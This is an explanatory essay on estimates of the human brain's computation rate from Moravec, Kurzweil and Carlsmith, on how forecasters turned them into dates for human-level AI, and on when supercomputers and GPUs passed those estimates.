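# Why computers that match the brain's operation rate have not produced human-level AI, and whether counting training compute answers the objection

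## What does it mean for a computer to match the brain's operation rate?

Since the 1970s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain. They estimate how many elementary operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, and use that figure to judge when machines might be able to think. The best known of these writers are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. The fastest supercomputers passed the common estimates between about 2002 and 2018, but human-level AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, did not follow. Later forecasters, most prominently Ajeya Cotra, counted the computation needed to train a mind instead of the computation needed to run one. The original estimates measured less than the phrase "matching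 the brain" suggests, and what they measured partly determines whether the later change was a sound correction or a way of never being wrong.

### Rates and totals

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a computer's version of scientific notation. Working out 2.5 × 4.1 takes one FLOP. A FLOP count measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures how fast a computer performs them. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI runs), reaches about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s.

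Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, which stands for million instructions per second. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put the speed of a 1997 personal computer at a little over 100 MIPS. MIPS do not convert exactly into FLOP/s, because some instructions are not arithmetic, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. But estimates for the brain differ by several orders of magnitude, so most people ignore the difference between the units and treat 10^14 instructions per second as roughly 10^14 FLOP/s.

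Runtime compute is the rate of computation needed to run a finished system, in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total computation used to produce it, in FLOP. A system that needs little runtime compute can need a great deal of training compute. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises objects in pictures. It uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture, so labelling ten pictures a second requires 10^11 FLOP/s. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP. A computer running at 10^11 FLOP/s would have needed 10^8 seconds, more than three years, to train it.

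A biological anchor is a quantity estimated from biology and used to guess how much computation human-level AI needs. The brain's operation rate serves as a runtime anchor: if 10^15 FLOP/s suffices for the brain's work, then a computer of that speed is fast enough, given the right program. (The brain's total computation from birth to adulthood is another anchor, and belongs with training.)

### Moravec's retina

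Moravec was comparing computers with nervous systems by 1978, when he wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* and derived a gap of one million between the two in two different ways. His best-known estimate came twenty years later and starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina performs the first stage of vision and passes its results to the brain along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. As Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes it, each fibre reports on one patch of the image and indicates an edge or a movement there, and the whole retina renews its report about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a video image. Hence:

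1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

This argument is attractive because it requires knowing only what the retina outputs and how much computation a program needs to produce the same output, not how a neuron computes. Nearly all the risk of error comes from the last step, multiplying the retina estimate up to the whole brain. Scaling by size assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain, wherever it lies, does about as much useful work as a cubic millimetre of retina, and that programs for speech or planning could be as efficient as programs for finding edges. Scaling by neuron count instead gives a different answer. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio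 of 1,000, which would lower the estimate to 10^12. Carlsmith tried mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got factors from 10^3 to 10^6, so the same retina estimate can give anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

The first steps are also open to objection. The retina anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light, and Moravec's hundred instructions cover none of this. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells do better on natural images than most simpler models. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, which depend on the size of the image and on how the networks would grow to cover a million cells.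 A network built to predict the cells' firing accurately may also use more computation than is needed to do what the cells do.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons achieve together. He knew this was too little to simulate the individual neurons, because his total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, and a neuron can emit 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. He checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain figure, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check rules out very little, because no one has measured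 that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded equally plausible.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough treatment of the question. He wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts, and he sorted the possible estimates into four methods. He trusts the "mechanistic" method most. It estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance.

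The parts of the brain that matter most here are neurons, which send out brief electrical pulses called spikes, and synapses, the junctions where a spike from one neuron affects another. Earlier authors had mostly counted synapses, guessed how often each is active, and multiplied. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005, he used nearly the same method, with a reset time of five milliseconds per connection, and got about 10^16. He also gave an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation accurate enough to preserve a personality, allowing a thousand calculations for each event at a synapse. His estimates of 10^14 and 10^15, based on programs that reproduce parts of the hearing system and the cerebellum, bring the range of his figures to five orders of magnitude.

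Carlsmith's sum has the same form and a much lower rate of activity:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The evidence for the low firing rate is mainly about energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex can average only about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons. If Lennie is right, Kurzweil's 200 per second is too high by a factor of at least 200, and using Carlsmith's rates instead lowers Kurzweil's 1999 estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations per second.

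The number of FLOP to allow per spike is more of a judgement. On the simplest view, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, the weight of the synapse, which a computer can model with one addition. The upper figure of 100 leaves room for the way the effect rises and decays over some milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP, and for things nobody has thought of. The estimate also counts no operations for a synapse when no spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step. With steps of a millisecond, this means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, a figure that must still be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update.

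### What one neuron computes

The estimate must include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, as well as the computation for synapses. This addition is not negligible, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a model that computes whether a neuron fires a thousand times a second does so far more often than the neuron actually fires. The number of operations depends on which model of the neuron one considers adequate. Carlsmith's examples, multiplied by 10^11 neurons, are as follows.

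| Model of a single neuron | Cost for the whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit of the kind used in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane, 1,200 FLOP per millisecond | 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed model of one cortical cell | 10^21 |
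| The detailed model of the cortical cell itself | 10^24 (very rough) |

The fourth row, the most interesting evidence for a high figure, comes from a 2020 preprint by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A network of seven layers with 128 channels each predicted the spikes almost perfectly and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So the difficulty comes from one identifiable mechanism rather than the general complexity of the biology. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications,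 each with an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity, which is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell and about 2 × 10^21 for a brain.

Carlsmith does not think this should move the estimate up by four orders of magnitude, at least not yet. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and expect that someone will find a smaller one. They required it to predict every spike and the exact voltage, which may be more precision than the brain uses. Multiplying by 10^11 also assumes that every neuron needs as much computation as a pyramidal cell. And a system can be hard to predict without doing much computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this last objection, in which a living pyramidal cell is taught a task that such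 a network can learn, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's technical advisers, was very sceptical that a single cell could do it. A success would be strong evidence that the simple models leave out something large.

Dario Amodei, another of the advisers, argued for a low estimate of the computation in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals. On his account, most of what they compute amounts to adding up the inputs on a branch and passing the sum through a simple curve. Dendrites form a tree, and a tree cannot have more such branches than it has inputs. At 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each curve, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP without branches and 1,120 with ten branches that each apply their own curve. Even a branch for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold. This is a good argument that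 dendrites add relatively little to an estimate that already counts every input at every time-step. It is weaker for Carlsmith's own estimate, which counts only spikes, because a hundred or a thousand dendritic operations in every millisecond could still multiply that estimate by a hundred or a thousand.

Accounting for learning raises the estimate only modestly. Training an artificial network by the usual method takes about twice as much computation per step as running it, and several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted favoured a similar factor for the brain. Slow processes such as the growth of new synapses happen too rarely to add much computation. Carlsmith's overall estimate using the mechanistic method is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

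### The other three methods

The "functional" method, which Moravec used, is to find a part of the brain whose job a program can do and scale up the program's computation to the whole brain. Carlsmith applied it to the visual cortex as well as the retina. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise perhaps ten pictures a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up requires guessing what share of the visual cortex works on this task and how much more computation the program would need to become as good as a person. Depending on those guesses, the estimate for the whole brain ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published with the report, Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", and they support only his weak conclusion that the mechanistic range is probably not far too low.

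The "limit" method relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts. With the same power, an ideal computer could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 if it used the multiplying circuits of present-day chips. This is not quite a firm ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain might not work by operations that erase bits as a FLOP does. Still, most of the experts Carlsmith asked about it were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

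The last method, "communication", estimates the brain's computing power from its capacity to move signals, assuming that a well-designed system would not have much of one without the other. Christiano's rough comparison with a V100 chip suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, counted spikes through synapses as steps through a network, then converted these to FLOP/s using the ratio it had found in eight supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either figure.

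### Why the estimates lie so far apart

The estimates differ mainly because authors disagree about how much detail is necessary. Measurement error explains little of the spread, since neuron counts are good to within a small factor and synapse counts to within about ten. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. They arrived at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that tracks only the average activity of populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cell's metabolism, and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. At a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level to fall between the spiking network and the metabolism, a range of seven orders of magnitude.

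Emulation also requires more than Moravec or Carlsmith do, because copying a particular brain without understanding it means keeping every detail that might matter. A computer that only has to do the brain's work can leave out whatever that work does not require, but neuroscientists cannot yet say what that is. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the difficulty in 2017 by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, the methods revealed interesting patterns without showing how it processes information.

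Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 per cent. He admits that the people willing to talk to him may have favoured low figures. Some later estimates are lower still. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author estimates that about a thousand GPUs could run a thousand instances of a brain-sized network, or about one GPU per instance.

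### What the number leaves out

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation is enough to match the brain, not the least that would do. He compares his task to planning a bridge after seeing only one. Counting the bricks in that bridge can show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would work. A more efficient design might therefore need much less computation than the brain estimate. The figure also doesn't mean that the brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, just as one can't say how many bricks a steel bridge equals without first saying what the comparison is for. The estimates assume ample memory and fast enough data transfer to the processors, so a computer that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s may still fail to match the brain if it lacks either.

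The number is an estimate of the computing power needed to run a program that already exists. Carlsmith repeats this point with reason. When he wrote, Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, already performed some 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of the range he favours, yet he did not infer that human-level AI was near. Creating the program is a separate task, and he allows that it might prove prohibitively difficult. *Brain Efficiency* likewise holds that the obstacle is a lack of knowledge about the brain's algorithms rather than a lack of chips. Moravec granted a version of the point in an exchange with critics (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), writing that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as trillions of operations per second.

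## What did forecasters predict would follow once hardware matched the brain?

To turn an estimate of the brain's operation rate into a forecast, a forecaster also needs a growth curve for computers and an estimate of how long the programming will take once the hardware exists. The forecaster must also decide whether the relevant computer is the fastest in the world or one that an ordinary laboratory can afford. The absence of human-level AI on brain-rate supercomputers clearly contradicts a forecast only if the forecaster chose the fastest computer and allowed almost no time for programming. Hardly any of the well-known forecasters published such a forecast.

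### Moravec's dates up to the mid-1990s

In the 1970s, Moravec came closest to predicting that human-level AI would arrive as soon as hardware matched the brain. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and thought the machines hopelessly slow. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performed about 10^12 operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers managed 10^6. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he thought of closing the gap by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. He estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could do this in about ten years for a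 few billion dollars. Researchers would develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew, so he presumably expected the hardware and the program to mature together.

No such project followed. By the end of the decade he was predicting human-level AI on a supercomputer in about twenty years, provided that people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he thought even that unlikely, and from then on he tied human-level AI to the price of computers instead of the speed of the fastest one. He made this change some fifteen years before any computer reached his estimate of the brain's operation rate, so he did not invent the delay to explain why computers that fast had failed to produce human-level AI.

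In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second, a figure he scaled up from the retina. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. The price of that speed would therefore fall by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, which is a little over thirteen halvings, or one every eighteen months.

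Readers have long disagreed about which of the two hardware dates in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) was meant for AI. *Re: Hans Moravec* (Atkins, 1999) reproduces an earlier mailing-list message complaining that Moravec, who by then expected AI in 2040, had pushed it back by "ten to thirty years" in about ten years. The range is that wide because the writer did not know whether to count from 2010 or 2030. But the book also gives a date for AI. A heading on page 68 reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and the publisher's description also says Moravec expected human equivalence in machines within forty years. A couple of pages after that heading, he describes a robot that will work beside people in half a century, about 2038, with far better reasoning than a human's and roughly equal perception and movement.

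Moravec gave similar dates in the following years. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper in a NASA collection from the early 1990s, he kept the figure of 10^13 and expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. He predicted robots that reason, with most human abilities, between 2030 and 2040, and machines able to replace people in every essential task after 2050. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he gave 2040 as the date for robots as smart as people.

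### The 1998 position

By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing rate to 10^14 operations per second, or 100 million MIPS, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The largest supercomputers of that year did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He judged them to be within a factor of a hundred of the brain and wrote that their successors ten years later would be "more than powerful enough". So he expected brain-rate hardware by about 2008, but in the same passage he denied that AI would come with it. He asked why anyone would devote a scarce $20 million machine to creating a single imitation person when real people were plentiful and cheap. He thought supercomputers were needed for other work, mostly physical simulations, that no cheaper machine could do.

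Moravec argued that a humanlike machine makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human, and he took $1,000 as a suitable price for its computer. He thought that computer performance was doubling every twelve months in the late 1990s. At that rate, the price of a $20 million machine from 2008 would fall to $1,000 after a little over fourteen doublings, in the early 2020s. Moravec himself predicted that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

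He also gave a historical reason for ignoring the fastest machines. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so laboratories used the industry's progress to buy cheaper computers and more of them. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent it their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs reached the level of the world champion while robots were still at the level of insects.

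Moravec was less clear about when human-level AI itself would arrive. The title and abstract of his 1998 paper are only about when the hardware would. In its last pages, he compares human skills to a landscape that computing power is slowly flooding. The water has reached the foothills of chess and theorem-proving, and at the current rate it will cover the high peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century. That puts human-level AI at about 2048, some twenty years after the cheap hardware. Yet a month after the paper appeared, he told a correspondent that he was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". These dates do not fit together well enough to attribute a single predicted year to him in 1998, but both are at least a decade after the supercomputer he expected in 2008.

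The shorter dates depend on Moravec's belief that programming would not cause long delays once the hardware was cheap. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he argued that the work needed no great theories or insights, because evolution had reached intelligence by small steps and engineers could follow the same route, consulting the biological answers as they went. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for the work, and hoped that it would one day be much larger than the information industry. He estimated that evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and inferred that a feasible amount of trial and error would suffice. No industry could run 10^18 experiments with robots, so his argument depends on how much of that trial and error engineers can skip.

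Moravec recognized that training and running a system might need different machines. He expected robots to learn most of what they knew and noted that, unlike animals, they could pass on their learning by copying it. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process the training data and produce finished programs for the robots to run. A thousand times his figure for the brain is 10^17 operations per second. But he never asked how long the factory computer would have to run, so he had a rate for training but no total number of operations. The extra power would not have changed his dates by much, because when a robot's computer costs $1,000, one a thousand times as powerful should cost about $1 million, which a large company could easily pay.

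### Hanson's question

Moravec had blamed thirty years of slow progress in AI on 1-MIPS computers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published in the same journal as Moravec's 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computers he meant. If the pace of progress depends on the median researcher's computer, then one could speed up AI enormously by dismissing nearly all the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest computer available to any AI researcher, then Moravec needed to show how powerful the largest ones were between 1960 and 1990, and his figures described only ordinary ones.

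If the largest machine matters, human-level AI should follow soon after someone devotes a brain-rate supercomputer to building it, which on Moravec's dates could be about 2008. If the typical machine matters instead, little progress need occur until the 2020s.

Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer, and that the special machines built as substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. As for dismissing people, he said that giving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the rest would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. Hanson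 pointed out that by Moravec's own logic this was still a good trade, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the people would give each of them ten times as much.

Moravec partly conceded when challenged this way. He wrote that if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight, other bottlenecks would become more important, though he still thought computer power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998. A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, exactly his figure for the brain. So he had said that giving such a supercomputer to a small group would not be enough ten years before he expected one to exist.

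Four days later he sent Hanson a small model of his idea. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, the cost of computing power halves every year, and human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one workstation | 20 |
| 500 | twice as much | 19 |
| 125 | eight times as much | 17 |
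| 10 | a supercomputer costing $10 million a year | 14 |

The first row is arithmetic, since going from 100 to 10^8 MIPS is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. The other rows hold only if the smaller group can make all the discoveries of the larger one in less time, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could. He wrote that much of the progress in computing had come from luck, which depends on making enough attempts. Hanson answered that this was only the start of a model, and that finishing it would require knowing how many trials AI takes, what each costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He added that if researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

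Moravec had two independent reasons for expecting a delay. The economic reason, that nobody would spend a supercomputer on imitating one person, disappears once somebody decides to pay. The reason from trial and error remains, because one expensive machine still gives only a few people the chance to experiment. The model has a delay between the first brain-rate supercomputer and AI, but none between a researcher's ordinary computer reaching the brain figure and AI, and this is where his forecast was most open to being proved wrong. Counting from 1998, year 20 is 2017. A fair test of this version of his forecast should therefore look at the computers on researchers' desks as well as at supercomputers.

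Hanson also objected to Moravec's evidence that computing speed sets the pace of AI progress. Moravec's examples of success were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing speed limited them, and had chosen fields where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew. Progress that tracks hardware in the first group is little evidence that it will do so in the second. Moravec agreed in his reply that knowledge was needed, but left open whether it would accumulate as fast as computers improved.

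### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and criticizes forecasts based on the brain, has spread a much cruder prediction. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) contains a dialogue that opens in 1988 with a character called Hans Moravec, who predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". The character reasons that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers will reach this speed by about 2010, so strong AI should arrive around then. He adds that even two errors of an order of magnitude in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky soon relabels the speaker "Imaginary Moravec", so the lines are plainly not quotations, but he treats the forecast as a real one that failed and bases his case against later forecasts on it. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate,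 repeated the 2010 date.

Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, who had also advised Carlsmith, called the portrayal of Moravec uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer and the $1,000 personal computer, and took Moravec to have meant something like "between 2010 and 2030", with broad error bars. Gwern Branwen pointed to the 1998 paper, where Moravec dates cheap hardware to the 2020s and treats it as a prerequisite, without committing to how long the research would take afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, relayed Jacob Cannell's reference to the heading on page 68. He then skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50.

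Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have been updating the mistake in 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. But the later date was not an update, because the 1988 book already gives both dates, 2010 for an expensive computer and about 2028 for human equivalence. The commenters are right about the wording. At least one earlier reader, the novelist Damien Broderick, had also taken the book to mean the later date. He remarked on a mailing list in 2000 that Moravec's date had been 2030 in *Mind Children* and 2040 in its successor, *Robot*. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*, did not dispute this and replied that he had moved his own estimate from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, "so it all balances out."

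A defender of Yudkowsky could still argue that anyone who thinks hardware sets the pace should expect AI from the first machine that is fast enough. But that is a criticism of Moravec's reasoning, not a description of what he predicted, and his exchange with Hanson contains at least the outline of an answer. The distinction matters when judging his record, because a forecast of AI for 2010 would have failed long ago, while one for 2028 has two years left.

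### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Ray Kurzweil also predicted a gap between brain-rate hardware and human-level AI, and he allotted more of it to software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it around 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so around 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16 and kept roughly the same hardware dates, but he did not expect machines to pass for human in conversation, the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, until 2029. In the intervening years, he expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, build working models of its regions, and by the mid-2020s understand its methods well enough to use them in software. He kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil thus allowed nearly two decades between the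 first brain-rate supercomputer and human-level AI, and he did not expect human-level AI in 2010.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to predicting that the AI would arrive at the same time as the hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1997) argued that an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, a higher bar than the other forecasters set, would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom put the brain's operation rate between 10^14 operations per second, which is Moravec's figure, and 10^17, which allows for simulating every neuron individually. He expected computers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. The lower bound would be enough only if researchers could simulate groups of a thousand neurons very efficiently. In 1997 nobody knew enough about the neocortex,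 the brain's folded outer layer, to do this, but Bostrom thought the knowledge might also be available by 2004 to 2008.

Bostrom therefore thought human-level AI was possible in the first decade of the century, though he did not predict it. He later added dated postscripts to the paper as new supercomputers appeared. These track progress in hardware, which is the part of the forecast that is easy to measure. The other part, understanding of the cortex, has no comparable measure, and it was the part that fell behind schedule.

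Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, published his forecasts on his personal blog. At the end of 2011 he left his estimate for human-level AI unchanged, as a probability distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. Because the forecast covers a range of years, there is no single year in which it fails. Most of the probability falls well after the first supercomputers that matched the brain's operation rate, in the period when Moravec and Kurzweil expected hardware of that speed to be cheap.

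Almost none of these forecasts predicted that AI would arrive with the first computer to match the brain's operation rate, and the clearest one that did comes from a fictional character.

| Forecast | Brain figure, operations per second | First brain-rate machine | Human-level AI | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI with the first machine* | | | | |
| Moravec's proposal of 1974 | 10^12 | about 1984, if funded | no separate date | none |
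| "Moravec" in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* | 10^13 | about 2010 | about 2010 | none |
| *AI possible at once, but probably later* | | | | |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004 to 2008 at the lower bound | superintelligence by about 2033 | knowledge of the cortex |
| *AI after a delay* | | | | |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010 | about 2028 | price of computers |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | about 2008 | from about 2020 to 2048 | price, and trial and error by many researchers |
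| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | 2 × 10^16, then 10^16 | about 2010 | 2029 | models of the brain to copy in software |
| Legg, 2011 | – | – | peak 2025, mean 2028 | – |

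## When did hardware pass the brain estimates, and what was it used for?

The hardware dates in these forecasts are easy to check against the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. A machine's rank depends on the FLOP/s it sustains while running Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations.

| Threshold, FLOP/s | First machine on the list to pass it | Linpack speed, FLOP/s | Date | Brain estimates at this level |
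|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 3.6 × 10^13 | June 2002 | Moravec, 1988; bottom of Carlsmith's range |
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L, United States | 1.4 × 10^14 | June 2005 | Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's lower bound |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, United States | 1.03 × 10^15 | June 2008 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough |
| 10^16 | K computer, Japan | 1.05 × 10^16 | November 2011 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
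| 10^17 | Summit, United States | 1.2 × 10^17 | June 2018 | Bostrom's upper bound; top of Carlsmith's range |
| 10^18 | Frontier, United States | 1.1 × 10^18 | June 2022 | Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network |

The first crossing, by the Earth Simulator, came with an unusually large jump in speed. The machine was almost five times as fast as the previous leader, IBM's ASCI White, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, and eWeek reported that it had as much computing power as the next 12 machines together. BlueGene/L took first place in 2004 and passed 10^14 the following year, after IBM enlarged it. It had reached 4.8 × 10^14 by the time Roadrunner overtook it, according to HPCwire's *The View from the Top* (2008).

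Yudkowsky's dialogue dates Moravec's machine of 10^13 operations per second to 2008. That year Roadrunner became the first machine to reach 10^15, a hundred times Moravec's figure, according to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008). The Earth Simulator had passed 10^13 in 2002.

With the dates corrected, the hardware forecasts look accurate. Moravec expected 10^14 operations per second by about 2008, and it came in 2005. Kurzweil's 10^16 came about a year late, and both of Bostrom's bounds were reached within the periods he gave. Moravec also predicted in 1988 that 10^13 operations per second would be available for $10 million before 2010. Roadrunner cost $100 million, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop*, so at the same price per operation a machine of 10^13 FLOP/s would have cost about $1 million in 2008. The fastest machines then improved more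 slowly. Each tenfold increase had taken about three years, but the one from 10^16 to 10^17 took nearly seven. The leader in June 2026 was LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that runs Linpack at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

### Single chips and AI clusters

Moravec tied human-level AI to cheap computers, so the dates for single chips matter to his forecast at least as much as the dates for supercomputers. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, with a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives its price as about $10,000. In the small model that Moravec sent to Hanson, ordinary workstations reach that speed, and AI arrives, in the same year. In 2018 Nvidia put similar circuits into a graphics card for video games, the RTX 2080 Ti, which cost $1,000 to $1,200 and had a peak slightly above 10^14 FLOP/s. The card matched Moravec's estimate for the brain at close to his price, a little before the 2020s,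 when he expected it.

The next factor of ten came in 2022 with Nvidia's H100, which reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s but costs tens of thousands of dollars. The $2,000 RTX 5090, released in 2025, exceeds 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, but reaches only about 4 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers.

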